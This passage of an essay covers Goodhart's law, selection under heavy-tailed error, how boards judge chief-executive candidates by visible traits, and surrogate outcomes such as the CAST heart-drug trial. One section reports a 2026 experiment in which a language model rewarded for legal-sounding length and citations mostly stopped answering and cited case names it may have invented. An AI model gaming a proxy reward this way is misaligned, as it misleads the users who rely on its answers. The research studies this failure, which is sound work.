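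Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, though more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives new figures after a reader found a mistake in their simulation. If each of three investments is better than the next by one standard deviation of the error, the executive picks the best one 73 percent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first reported. With gaps of three standard deviations, the executive picks the best one 98 percent of the time, and the average disappointment falls to 0.07.

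Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic forecast, not a bad decision. That holds as long as the board only ranks candidates it has measured equally well. The board can make a bad choice when it compares the winner with someone it knows better, because the winner's score probably includes good luck and the other person's score includes much less luck, good or bad.

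Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what the board knew beforehand, which pulls high estimates down towards the average. Suppose candidates' true abilities average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. An internal candidate scores 65, and because colleagues have watched her for ten years, the error in her score has a standard deviation of only 5. An outsider scores 75 after two interviews, with an error of 15. By the formula above, 80 percent of the insider's lead over the average is real, which gives an expected ability of 62. Only 31 percent of the outsider's lead is real, which gives about 58, so the board should appoint the insider. If both scores had the same error, the correction would lower both and leave their order unchanged.

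To apply the correction, the board has to know how much candidates really differ and how noisy each score is. A reader of Muehlhauser's article objected that it is not obvious what to assume. A company that makes many comparisons at once can estimate both from the results. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon, 2019) develops methods of this kind for large online experiments, where analysts usually treat each version under test as if it were the only one. A board that appoints a chief executive every few years has no such set of results. It also has to assume something about extreme errors, because shrinking every score by the same percentage is correct for bell curves but not in general.

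### Three kinds of error

When errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are so rare that an outstanding score is still good evidence of ability. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values far more often. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the shape of the tail can determine whether further selection helps the goal, stops helping or does harm.

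They keep the equation *M* = *G* + error and the assumption that *G* and the error are independent. The chooser selects only the top share α of candidates by score, so a smaller α means more optimisation pressure. They then track the correlation between score and goal among the remaining candidates. They formally define the weak Goodhart effect as a correlation close to zero and the strong effect as a negative correlation.

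Their first case has a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponential error, whose probability of exceeding *x* is exp(−λ*x*). A candidate with goal *g* clears a bar of *m* if the error is at least *m* − *g*. Once the bar is above 1, every candidate needs a positive error to clear it, and the probability of a large enough error is exp(−λ*m*) × exp(λ*g*). Raising the bar changes only the first factor, which is the same for every candidate. Good and bad candidates therefore drop out at the same rate, so the average goal of those who remain stops rising, and their goals have zero correlation with their scores.

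In the second case, goal and error both follow bell curves. The correlation between score and goal among top scorers again tends to zero, but extremely slowly. If it is 0.9 among all candidates, it is about 0.54 in the top 1 percent and still about 0.36 in the top millionth. But the average goal rises from 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in the top 1 percent to about 4.5 in the top millionth. The correlation falls because top scorers have nearly equal scores, and such small differences are a poor guide to differences in the goal. A board that saw the correlation fall in its records could wrongly conclude that selection had stopped working.

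In the third case, the goal again lies between 0 and 1, but the error follows a power law, so doubling the size of an error divides its probability by a fixed number. An error large enough to clear a high bar will probably exceed the amount needed by a wide margin. Suppose the density of the error falls as *x* to the power −3.5 and the bar is at 3. Candidates with a goal of 0 need an error of at least 3 to pass, and those who pass score 5 on average. Candidates with a goal of 1 need an error of at least 2, and those who pass score about 4.3 on average. Among candidates who pass, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher, and the correlation between goal and score becomes negative.

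The table compares all three kinds of error for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. In every column, the correlation between the proxy and the goal among all candidates is 0.9. The power law is the one just described.

| Candidates kept | Average goal, bell-curve error | Average goal, exponential error | Average goal, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 49% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
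| Top 10% | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.56 |

If the error follows a power law, a board that keeps only the top 0.01 percent of scorers loses most of the improvement it would get by keeping the top 10 percent. The average goal value falls back towards 0.5 but not below it, so even extreme selection does no worse on average than a random draw.

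If the goal itself has a heavy tail, the outcome depends on whether the goal's tail or the error's is heavier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation between proxy and goal among top scorers tends to 1 as selection becomes stricter, so the proxy improves. For example, if a few chief executives are many times better than the rest, an extraordinary score is more likely to come from one of them than from an extraordinary error. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation again turns negative.

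### The rule of the top 49 percent

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rule of thumb, keeping a share of candidates no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the goal. This is roughly the top 48 percent at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 percent at 0.99. Keeping only the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

The rule applies when the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, but not to bell curves. With bell curves, the average goal value of the selected candidates keeps rising as selection becomes stricter, and the correlation among top scorers persists far longer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, in this case, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 remains informative until the chooser keeps only about two candidates in 100 billion.

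The rule gives only the order of magnitude, so even for power laws it tends to set the stopping point too early. In the power-law column of the table, the correlation among the remaining candidates turns negative at about the top quarter, but the average goal peaks only at about the top tenth. The two points differ because a few enormous scores can make the correlation negative while a higher bar is still removing more bad candidates than good ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a case where the goal has a power-law tail as well and the errors are small. The rule would then mean stopping at one candidate in 256, but in their calculation harm appears only at around one in 4 million.

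### When luck lasts

Denrell, Liu and Le Mens had already found a similar pattern in the study of firms in *When More Selection Is Worse* (2017), and their work explains why the three columns differ. Suppose the board raises its bar slightly. Unskilled candidates needed more luck than skilled ones to reach the old bar. If luck follows a bell curve, candidates who needed a lot of it are unlikely to have much to spare, so the unskilled drop out faster and the remaining group improves. If luck is exponentially distributed, both groups are equally likely to have some to spare. If it follows a power law, candidates who needed the most luck are likely to have the most to spare, so the skilled drop out faster.

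One simulation has 50 firms, each with high or low skill. In every period, new firms replace the worst-performing 10 percent. Each firm's luck is fixed when it enters. When luck follows a bell curve, the proportion of skilled firms keeps rising. When luck follows a very heavy-tailed distribution, the proportion rises at first and later falls back to nearly one half, where it began. In that case, a firm that has survived 100 periods is less likely to be skilled than one that has survived 20.

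The decline disappears if firms only have to pass a fixed standard instead of one that keeps rising. It also disappears if every firm draws new luck in each period, even from the same heavy-tailed distribution. Surviving then means passing many separate tests, and the early ones remain informative because no firm needs extreme luck to pass them. But if a candidate's company still depends on one lucky product, ten good years may give a board little more evidence about the candidate than the first year did.

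Denrell and colleagues prove that, as the bar rises, the proportion of skilled candidates returns to its starting level if and only if the error is long-tailed. An error is long-tailed if, when it is known to exceed a very high level, it will almost certainly exceed that level by any given further amount too. The result casts doubt on one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's computer calculations, which used log-normal error (error whose logarithm follows a bell curve). They found that the average goal rose, fell and then rose to a new high, but warned that the numbers might be unreliable. Log-normal errors are long-tailed, so if the goal is bounded, any such second rise would eventually have to reverse.

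### When the error depends on the goal

All these results assume that good and bad candidates have the same kind of luck. They may not, since a reckless manager's results vary more than a careful one's. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March. In this model, the winner among a very large number of competitors is likely to be the one with the most variable results, whatever its average.

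Suppose a board wants to hire a careful manager, and half the candidates are careful and half are reckless. Scores in each group follow a bell curve. The careful managers' scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the reckless managers' average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Careful managers make up about 62 percent of the candidates who score above 1, half of those above 2, and only 6 percent of those above 4. The board is therefore far less likely to get a careful manager by requiring a score above 4 than by drawing a name at random.

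El-Mhamdi and Hoang's last theorem shows that this kind of loss may have no limit. In their example, the goal has no lower limit. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier where the goal is worse. As the minimum score rises, the cases that reach it come increasingly from those where the goal is worst, and the expected value of the goal among them falls towards minus infinity.

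El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a system that recommends content to a user. The measure used to choose among versions of the system underestimates how much past recommendations shape the user's later preferences. Across 100,000 versions, the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8. The best version scores 56,539 on the goal, while the version with the highest score on the measure gets 986 on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not present this as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that the top scorer on a measure can do badly on the goal even when the two are highly correlated overall.

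Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study what happens when goal and error are not independent. They first let both follow bell curves, with variances *a* and *b* and a covariance *c*, which is positive if better candidates tend to get luckier scores. For a high bar *m*, the expected goal is about *m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*). With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, each extra point on the bar adds 0.67 to the expected goal if *c* is zero. It adds 0.62 if *c* is 0.3, because luck then makes up more of the score, and 0.78 if *c* is −0.3, which would describe good managers who interview modestly. As long as the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal rises without limit as the bar rises, although the correlation among top scorers fades to zero, a combination the paper calls benign.

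In the second case, the goal cannot fall below zero, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. As the score required for selection rises, the expected value of the goal falls toward zero, its lowest possible value. Surprisingly, at a given high score, the expected value is lower when the error has a lighter tail. At a score of 10, it is about 1/100 with one tail and about 1/1,000 with a lighter one. But a score of 10 is also ten times rarer with the lighter tail. Selecting a fixed share of candidates, such as the top 1 percent, instead gives an expected value of about 0.01 with either tail. The harm occurs because worse candidates tend to have larger errors, and a lighter tail does not change that.

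Majka and El-Mhamdi call an effect strong only in cases like this, where the goal falls to its minimum. They call an effect weak if the expected goal merely stays below some level short of its maximum, so the power-law column in the table is a weak effect, even though stricter selection lowers the average goal from 0.90 to 0.56. The older definition is more useful for a board deciding whether to extend its search, because it depends on whether more selection would make things worse.

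### How to tell which tail one faces

The overall correlation cannot show which of the three kinds of error is present, because it is 0.9 in every column of the table. Moderate selection cannot show it either, because all three give almost the same results down to the top 10 percent, where the power law does best. To see the difference, a board would have to know how well people in the top 1 percent actually perform. Even if it had hired 1,000 candidates at random and followed all of them for years, only ten would be in that group.

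A heavy tail in results might come from either the goal or the error, so seeing one doesn't show which is the cause. *How much does performance differ between people?* reviews evidence from many fields and finds that measures such as tests of general mental ability predict performance. It notes that these correlations would be consistent with either thin or heavy tails in the performance that one can predict beforehand.

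Denrell and colleagues suggest asking whether luck alone could produce an extreme result. Someone who usually runs 100 metres in 15 seconds will never run it in under 10 by luck, but a trader with no particular skill can have a spectacular year. Company profits seem closer to trading than to sprinting, because they depend on demand that managers cannot control. A mediocre producer may happen to make something that becomes fashionable. As a measure of a candidate, the recent results of their last company are therefore more likely to be enormously wrong than a rating from 1 to 10, which cannot be off by more than 9 points.

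A board can also learn about its errors without knowing anyone's true ability. If two interviewers score every candidate independently, the difference between their scores contains only error, and the board gets an observation from each candidate. Frequent enormous differences would be a warning. However, this method misses errors that both interviewers share, such as when a candidate's lucky product impresses them both.

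Some large data sets do include extreme scores. Liu and Tsay report an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American pop charts between 1980 and 2008. Acts with a top 20 hit reached only about 40th to 45th place on average with their next single. Those that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted position for their next single. A strong Goodhart effect would produce this pattern, which suggests that a record label should prefer the second group. However, the next chart position is also only a proxy for talent, and word of mouth can inflate a hit's success far more than it could inflate most measures of a manager.

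Evidence on earnings is less consistent. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compares the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off, and the top 1 percent scored slightly lower than those just below them. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö found the opposite in Finland and Norway, where average ability rises most steeply among the highest earners, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). The choice of scale does not seem to explain their result, since *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* finds the same steepening with standardised values and with percentiles. If researchers with national records reach opposite conclusions about neighbouring countries, a board cannot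 expect a handful of past appointments to show how well its own selection measure works among the highest scorers.

Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of which real tasks have heavy-tailed errors. AI developers are better placed than boards to run these studies because they can generate and score millions of outputs. The case for limiting how far developers optimise a score depends partly on the results.

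## Choosing a chief executive by visible traits

Luck can mislead a board even when candidates don't try to influence their scores, and candidates for a top job do try. Much of what a board sees in an interview also has little to do with management. A confident manner can be a useful sign of ability at first, then become useless or even misleading once boards rely on it.

Suppose 100 of 200 candidates are able managers, and that 70 of the able candidates have a confident manner but only 30 of the others do. A board that picks at random among the confident candidates gets an able manager 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if it picks from all 200. But because the board is selecting for manner rather than ability, it may choose one of the 30 confident candidates who manage badly, and it rules out the 30 able managers who don't seem confident.

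Candidates then learn what boards like. If a coach teaches the confident manner to half of those who lack it, 85 able and 65 less able candidates now have it, and the board's success rate falls to 57 percent. If everyone learns it, the rate is back to 50 percent. Able candidates with good records may not bother with coaching, however. If only the less able are coached, 100 less able and 70 able candidates look confident, and the success rate falls to 41 percent. The board would then do better to choose at random, and best of all to choose from the 30 candidates who still seem unsure of themselves, because all of them are able.

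A board that already knows a candidate's record learns even less from the candidate's manner, which is useful only if it shows something the record does not.

### A competent face

Looks should count for little when boards choose a chief executive, because they have years of results to study and months to decide. *A Corporate Beauty Contest* (Graham, Harvey and Puri, 2010) tested this in online experiments with nearly 2,000 people, recruited mainly through business schools. In one experiment, 765 participants saw photographs of 87 American chief executives, each paired with someone who was not a chief executive but was of the same sex and race and a similar age, with similar hair, glasses, clothing and expression. Participants picked the chief executive as the more competent-looking 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They rated the chief executives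 slightly more attractive but less likeable and less trustworthy. In a similar comparison, participants picked chief executives of large firms as more competent-looking than those of smaller firms, also 54 percent of the time.

Graham and colleagues contrast these small differences with an earlier experiment on American elections, in which the candidate who looked more competent had won 72 percent of Senate races.

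Other participants rated the faces of 138 chief executives from 1 to 5. An executive who scored 4 for looking competent earned about 7.5 percent more than one who scored 3. Part of that gap arises because large firms pay more, but 4 to 5 percent remained after the researchers adjusted for firm size, industry and the previous chief executive's pay. Attractiveness had no detectable link with pay, and none of the facial ratings had a statistically significant link with the firm's return on assets (its profit divided by the value of what it owns).

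Both estimates are imprecise, so the contrast between pay and performance is weaker than it sounds. The pay premium is roughly twice its standard error, barely enough to be statistically significant by the usual threshold. An extra point on the rating for looking competent was associated with a return on assets 0.3 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.2 to 0.3 points. A true difference of half a percentage point would fit these data, and it would be worth far more to a large firm than the cost of a 5 percent raise for its chief executive. The study gives some evidence that firms pay more to chief executives who look competent and no evidence that they benefit from doing so, but it cannot rule out a benefit.

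The researchers suggest that participants judged competence partly by how mature a face looked. Ten doctoral students rated how baby-faced each chief executive was, and the more baby-faced ones had lower ratings for competence and higher ones for likeability. Facial maturity is a poor guide to competence, since psychologists have found that baby-faced people tend, if anything, to be more intelligent than others.

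In the published version of the paper, Graham, Harvey and Puri (2017) add that the pay premium comes from executives hired from outside the firm. This makes sense if directors rely on looks when they know little about a candidate, since they have less need of a first impression when they have worked with an internal candidate for years.

### Do successful firms hire people who look the part?

Other researchers have found that faces do predict profits. In a 2008 study described in In-Mind's review *The Face of Leadership*, Rule and Ambady showed students photographs of 50 chief executives of large American companies. The students did not know who the executives were, but the ones they rated as better leaders ran more profitable companies. The review estimates that faces predict up to 14 percent of the differences in profit between companies (a correlation of about 0.37). Among firms where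 the chief executive makes many of the decisions, Wong and colleagues (2011) found better financial results when the chief executive's face was wider relative to its height.

Successful firms may simply hire people who look successful. Large firms earn larger profits whoever runs them, and Graham and colleagues found that the chief executives of large firms look more competent. Total profit could therefore correlate with how competent a chief executive looks, even if the chief executive contributed nothing to it.

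Rule and Ambady also studied the managing partners of large American law firms. The partners' college yearbook photographs predicted their firms' current profits as well as recent photographs did. This makes it unlikely that success gives people a successful look, but it is what one would expect if firms promote people who have looked like leaders since they were students.

A better test compares the same firm under different people. Wong and colleagues allowed for the firm's return on assets before the chief executive arrived, and Re and Rule allowed for profits under the predecessor and the successor. Both still found a link. In-Mind's reviewers conclude that there is a "kernel of truth" in leaders' looks, although Graham and colleagues made a similar adjustment and found no significant link. These findings do not flatly contradict each other, because the studies measured different traits,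 such as a wide face or a competent look.

Even a real link would be hard for a board to use, because it seems to vary by period and country. According to the review, ratings of American chief executives' faces predicted profits from 2005 to 2008 but not from 2009 to 2011. The traits that predict profits in Western companies do not predict them in leading Japanese or Chinese ones. In-Mind also suggests that people who look like leaders get more chances to lead, and learn from the experience. If so, looks predict performance partly because earlier employers chose by looks, and those employers could have produced equally good leaders by giving other people the same chances.

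### Which skills get a candidate hired

An interview reveals more than a photograph. *Are CEOs Different?* (Kaplan and Sorensen, 2017) analyses about 2,600 assessments of candidates for top posts by ghSMART, a consulting firm that charges at least $20,000 for each one. An interviewer spends four hours asking the candidate for specific examples from every previous job, then grades thirty characteristics. Four scales account for about half of the variation in the grades. One is general ability, because people who are graded highly on one characteristic tend to be graded highly on the rest. The other three scales run from execution to interpersonal skill, from charisma to analysis, and from strategy to detail. Candidates for chief executive have more general ability than candidates for other posts and lean more towards execution, charisma and strategy.

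Candidates for chief executive with one standard deviation more general ability were about 25 percent more likely to get the job. Those who leaned one standard deviation further towards interpersonal skill (listening, teamwork and respect for others) were about 18 percent more likely to get it. But in an earlier study of 316 candidates, Kaplan, Klebanov and Sorensen had found that chief executives who leaned towards execution (being fast, persistent and demanding) tended to be more successful. Kaplan and Sorensen infer from the two results that boards give interpersonal skills too much weight.

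The inference has a weakness, because researchers can see how well candidates do as chief executive only if a board hires them. If boards favour pleasant candidates, an abrupt one who gets the job anyway probably has some other strength, perhaps one the assessment missed. Execution skills would then look more valuable among chief executives than they are among candidates.

Later data also weaken the claim about hiring. *Have CEOs Changed?* (Decressin, Kaplan and Sorensen, 2024) extended the sample to 4,939 assessments, including 1,299 of candidates for chief executive. Boards again hired people with more interpersonal skill than those they turned down, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for the candidate's sex, the type of firm and whether the candidate already held the job. General ability still predicted who got the job. If boards do overvalue interpersonal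 skill, the effect is probably smaller than the earlier paper suggested.

New chief executives lean less towards charisma than they used to. Their average was 0.45 standard deviations above that of all executives in the sample before 2009, and 0.14 above it from 2009 onwards. The candidates boards considered changed by almost as much, so boards have not necessarily become less swayed by charisma.

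Candidates might also fake their answers. Kaplan and Sorensen think this is difficult in a four-hour interview about past conduct, and they point out that nobody knew of the four scales at the time. They also found that, among people ghSMART had assessed for other posts, those who scored like candidates for chief executive were more likely to become one later, in appointments that did not involve ghSMART. The assessments therefore capture something lasting. But becoming a chief executive depends on impressing a board, so this does not show that the same qualities help in running a firm.

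In a 2018 book, Botelho and Powell, two senior ghSMART executives, drew on the result about interpersonal skills and recommended that executives work hard to appear likeable in interviews. The more candidates follow this advice, the less interviewers can learn from a candidate's likeability about how that person treats colleagues.

### Charisma, fame and pay

In *CEO charisma, compensation, and firm performance*, Tosi, Misangyi and colleagues studied a sample of Fortune 500 companies over ten years. They asked the heads of finance and personnel to rate their chief executive's charisma. More charismatic chief executives were paid more, but charisma had no direct link with any measure of the firm's performance. It was associated with higher shareholder value in highly uncertain conditions.

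That exception could mean that charisma helps in a crisis, or that it impresses investors when they have little else to go on. The University of Florida's *CEO Charisma Affects Stock Prices* (2003) describes research by Fanelli showing that charisma influences stock market analysts' recommendations. Tosi adds that charisma does not make those recommendations more accurate, and that analysts tend to overrate firms' future earnings. A board that likes a candidate's manner and then checks the share price of the candidate's last company may therefore be judging charisma both times. Overall, studies of charisma and performance have given "equivocal results", according to Fanelli, Misangyi and Tosi (2009).

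Reputation seems a safer proxy than manner, because executives usually earn it through results. *Superstar CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2008) examines what happened after chief executives won national awards, mostly from business magazines, between 1975 and 2002. Winners had done unusually well beforehand, so some decline was likely even without the award, as it is for any top performer. Malmendier and Tate therefore compared each winner with the non-winner whose estimated chance of winning had been closest. They based these estimates on past share returns, firm size and other characteristics.

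Over the next three years, the winners' shares did 15 to 26 percent worse than those of the matched non-winners. Return on assets fell by four percentage points among winners, more than twice the fall among their matches, though this difference was not statistically significant. Winners' total pay rose by 44 percent around the time of the award, while their matches' pay did not rise significantly.

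Winning also seems to have changed how executives spent their time. Of the award winners, 6.8 percent sat on five or more outside boards, compared with 3.2 percent of others, and winners wrote more books. Their firms more often reported earnings that exactly matched analysts' forecasts, which can be a sign of adjusted accounts. The findings on books and boards are fragile, because both are rare and the results generally lose significance under a stricter statistical test. The matching was also limited to what outsiders can observe.

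The losses were concentrated in firms whose rules protect managers from shareholders. Where shareholders had strong rights, winners did not do significantly worse than their matches. Fame may do little damage when directors keep watching a famous chief executive. The pattern suggests that an award is a reason for a board hiring from outside to look more closely at what the candidate has done since receiving it.

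### When a visible trait stays informative

Boards have to judge candidates by what they can see, and some visible traits remain useful even when everyone knows that boards look for them. The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that a trait can distinguish able people from others if it is harder for the less able to acquire.

Suppose the job is worth $1 million more to a candidate than their next best option. Any candidate can learn a confident manner from a coach for $20,000, so they all do, and the board can't use it to judge ability. The board could instead ask for candidates who have rescued a failing division. If this takes an able manager effort worth $750,000 and a less able one effort worth $1.5 million, only able managers will find it worth doing, so the rule will work even if the board announces it in advance.

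The more an executive job pays, the harder a signal of ability must be to fake. If the job is worth $2 million more than the alternative, the less able manager also gains by making the effort, so the signal no longer distinguishes the abler one and the board has to set a harder test. A signal can also be wasteful. In Spence's basic model, education reveals who is able without making anyone more productive, so the effort produces nothing else of value, whereas rescuing a division also leaves the company with a working division.

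Spence distinguishes traits that people cannot change from signals. A mature face is nearly such a trait. Few candidates can fake one, but that does not help a board if mature-looking people were never better managers.

Computer scientists call the study of similar problems strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2016) introduced a model in which a decision-maker publishes a rule and people change their features whenever the gain outweighs the effort or expense. A decision-maker who expects this can adjust the rule. Suppose coaching can add up to 10 points to anyone's interview score and is worth the price. A board that wants people with an uncoached score of at least 70 can then require 80. Candidates with uncoached scores between 70 and 80 then have to pay for coaching to get the job they would have got before the requirement was raised.

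The adjustment also fails when some people can change their scores more easily than others. A candidate with a natural score of 65 and an excellent coach may reach 85, while one with a natural score of 75 and no coach is rejected.

Some candidates respond to a selection rule by becoming better managers. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming, which changes only the measured feature, from improvement, which also changes the quality behind it. Studying accounting for a finance test may also help a candidate make better investments, whereas hiring a speech coach would not. The paper shows that designing a rule to encourage improvement requires knowledge of cause and effect, which a board cannot get from past correlations alone. A board can reduce gaming by choosing tests on which acquiring the ability is the easiest way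 to score well.

### A language model rewarded for sounding like a lawyer

AI researchers can choose which visible traits to reward and watch a model learn to display them. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on yes-or-no legal questions, such as whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. They scored each response on its length and on how many citations and legal terms it contained, all surface marks of expertise, and gave no reward for correct answers. The model generated eight responses to each question, and training made it more likely to write like those that scored above the group's average.

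The researchers trained the model on 476 questions and held back 84 to check its progress. Their main results come from another 320 questions that were not in the training set. The model was instructed to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". Each response could be at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

| Result on the 320 questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
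| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |
| Responses that gave an answer | 90% | 11% |
| Correct answers, as a share of all questions | 50% | 7% |
| Correct answers, as a share of those given | 56% | 66% |

Accuracy on the 84 held-out questions fell early in training, from 50 percent after 15 steps to 44 percent after 30 and 33 percent after 45, while the score used for training rose. By the end of training, the model answered only five of the 84 questions and got one right. It answered only about 35 of the 320 questions, though those answers were right more often than before training. Neither set of answers is large enough to show whether the model's legal reasoning had changed. That reasoning had not been good at the start, when the model got half of the yes-or-no questions right.

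Most of the loss came from missing answers. The average response grew from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half, just below the limit, and the answer was supposed to come last. The model may have learned not to answer, or the limit may have cut the answer off. Sahoo and Shenk say that a test with a higher limit would show which happened. Either way, display used up space that the answer needed, much as a sales bonus takes an executive's time away from new products.

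Sahoo and Shenk also present a proof that never answering is the best response to a score of this kind. The proof is weaker than it sounds, because it assumes that a response can have the same citations, terms and length with or without an answer, so both versions earn the same score. The length limit does favour leaving the answer out, because including one leaves less room for legal discussion.

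The citations were hard to check by appearance. Software found 12 case names in the trained model's responses to the 84 questions, and all 12 passed an automatic format check. Five were "Boxx v. Long", which suggests that the model was repeating a pattern. Others resembled real cases, and the software had shortened some names, so only a search of a case database could show which ones the model had invented.

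The researchers had built a separate score to detect responses that merely looked expert. Because it depended mostly on length, nearly every response scored close to the maximum after training, and the score no longer distinguished good responses from bad ones.

Sahoo and Shenk deliberately chose a poor reward and ran the experiment once on one model, so their results illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often developers make this mistake. They suggest putting the answer first, limiting the reward for length, counting only citations that exist and rewarding correct answers. Any reward for correctness would favour adding the right answer to a long response. A short correct answer would need a reward of more than about 2 points to compete, because a bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 on the original measure, while responses in the second half of training averaged about 1.0.

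## When an early result stands in for a later one

A board that judges a chief executive by an early result, such as quarterly earnings, has to wait years to learn whether it was a good guide to later results. Researchers call an early result used this way a surrogate. Surrogates are often good guides, since a firm that earns more this year will usually earn more next year too. They mislead when an action improves the early result but damages the later one by a different route.

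### Prentice's condition and the surrogate paradox

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when the outcome they care about would take too long to measure in a trial. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for using an earlier result, called a surrogate, in its place. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment the patient received must not help them predict the outcome. In symbols, P(*Y* | *S*, *A*) = P(*Y* | *S*), where *A* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the later outcome.

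Suppose the treatment is a new bonus scheme, the surrogate is first-year earnings and the outcome is the firm's value in ten years. The condition holds if firms with the same first-year earnings end up equally valuable with or without the scheme. It fails if the scheme leads executives to raise earnings by cutting research, because firms with and without the scheme then have different prospects even when their earnings are equal.

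*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) separates two ways for the condition to fail. The treatment may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as the research cuts do, or the surrogate and the outcome may share an unmeasured cause. For example, people with a lot of free time tend to use an app heavily both this week and next year. Sending them more notifications may raise this week's use without giving them more free time, so next year's use may not rise.

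Either failure can produce the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that normally accompanies good outcomes but makes the outcome worse. Suppose the bonus scheme raises first-year earnings by $10 million, and each extra million adds $2 million to the firm's value in ten years because the firm reinvests it. The board would forecast a gain of $20 million. But if executives raised earnings by cancelling research that would have been worth $35 million, the firm ends up $15 million worse off. This can happen even if earnings and later value were highly correlated in past data, since most firms in the data may have raised their earnings in other ways.

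### The heart drugs in CAST

After a heart attack, damaged muscle can make the left ventricle contract before it has filled. As *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts, these extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping properly. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, so doctors expected the drugs to prevent sudden deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested that expectation. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, its 1,498 patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The researchers gave encainide or flecainide to 755 of them and a placebo to 743, and stopped the comparison early, after an average of ten months. By the final count, 63 of the patients on a drug had died (8.3 percent), compared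 with 26 of those on placebo (3.5 percent). The review reports that the risk of death on the drugs was 2.5 times the risk on placebo (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

The drugs did suppress the extra beats. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, arrhythmias and episodes of ischaemia (too little blood reaching the heart muscle) were about as common on the drugs as on placebo, but were more often fatal on the drugs. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the extra deaths to remaining ischaemia and scar tissue. The drugs therefore seem to have made damaged hearts less able to survive these events, an effect that a count of extra beats does not measure.

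CAST left open whether extra beats are harmful, because it could measure only the drugs' net effect on deaths. The drugs caused a net 48 deaths per 1,000 patients. If suppressing the beats saved 10 lives per 1,000, the drugs must have caused about 58 deaths per 1,000 in other ways. A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early, in 1992, because more patients were dying on it.

Both flecainide reviews argue that doctors then generalised too far by avoiding the drug in patients with kinds of heart disease that CAST had not covered. Most of the trial's patients had not had their blocked arteries widened or bypassed, as many would today. This objection is relevant to who should take flecainide now, but suppressing extra beats still failed as a surrogate in the trial's patients, who were the people doctors had hoped to protect.

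### Meeting the quarter's target

Many executives say they would sacrifice some value to meet a quarterly earnings target. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005). If the quarter's earnings looked likely to fall short of target, 80 percent said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance. Fifty-five percent would delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value, while only 8 percent would change their accounting assumptions.

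Executives in the survey also estimated how likely their company would be to go ahead with a hypothetical project. The project was worth doing, because it would return 16 percent and the firm's capital cost 12 percent. But it would lower this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share, and analysts expected $1.90 a share.

| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average probability of going ahead |
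|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project and its cost are the same in every row, but the probability of accepting the project drops by 21 points when the cost would make the firm miss its earnings target. The last row is harder to explain, because a firm that will miss by 50 cents anyway has no target left to protect, and the researchers had expected more executives to accept the project. Some of the reluctance must be about reporting lower earnings, whether or not the firm meets its target.

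Career concerns seem to matter more here than bonuses. More than three-quarters of the executives agreed that managers want to hit the target partly to protect their external reputation. The executives also said that investors believe any healthy firm can find an extra cent or two, so investors read a narrow miss as a sign of hidden trouble and sell the shares. An executive who delays a good project to avoid that reaction may therefore be making the best choice available, even if every firm would be better off without the practice.

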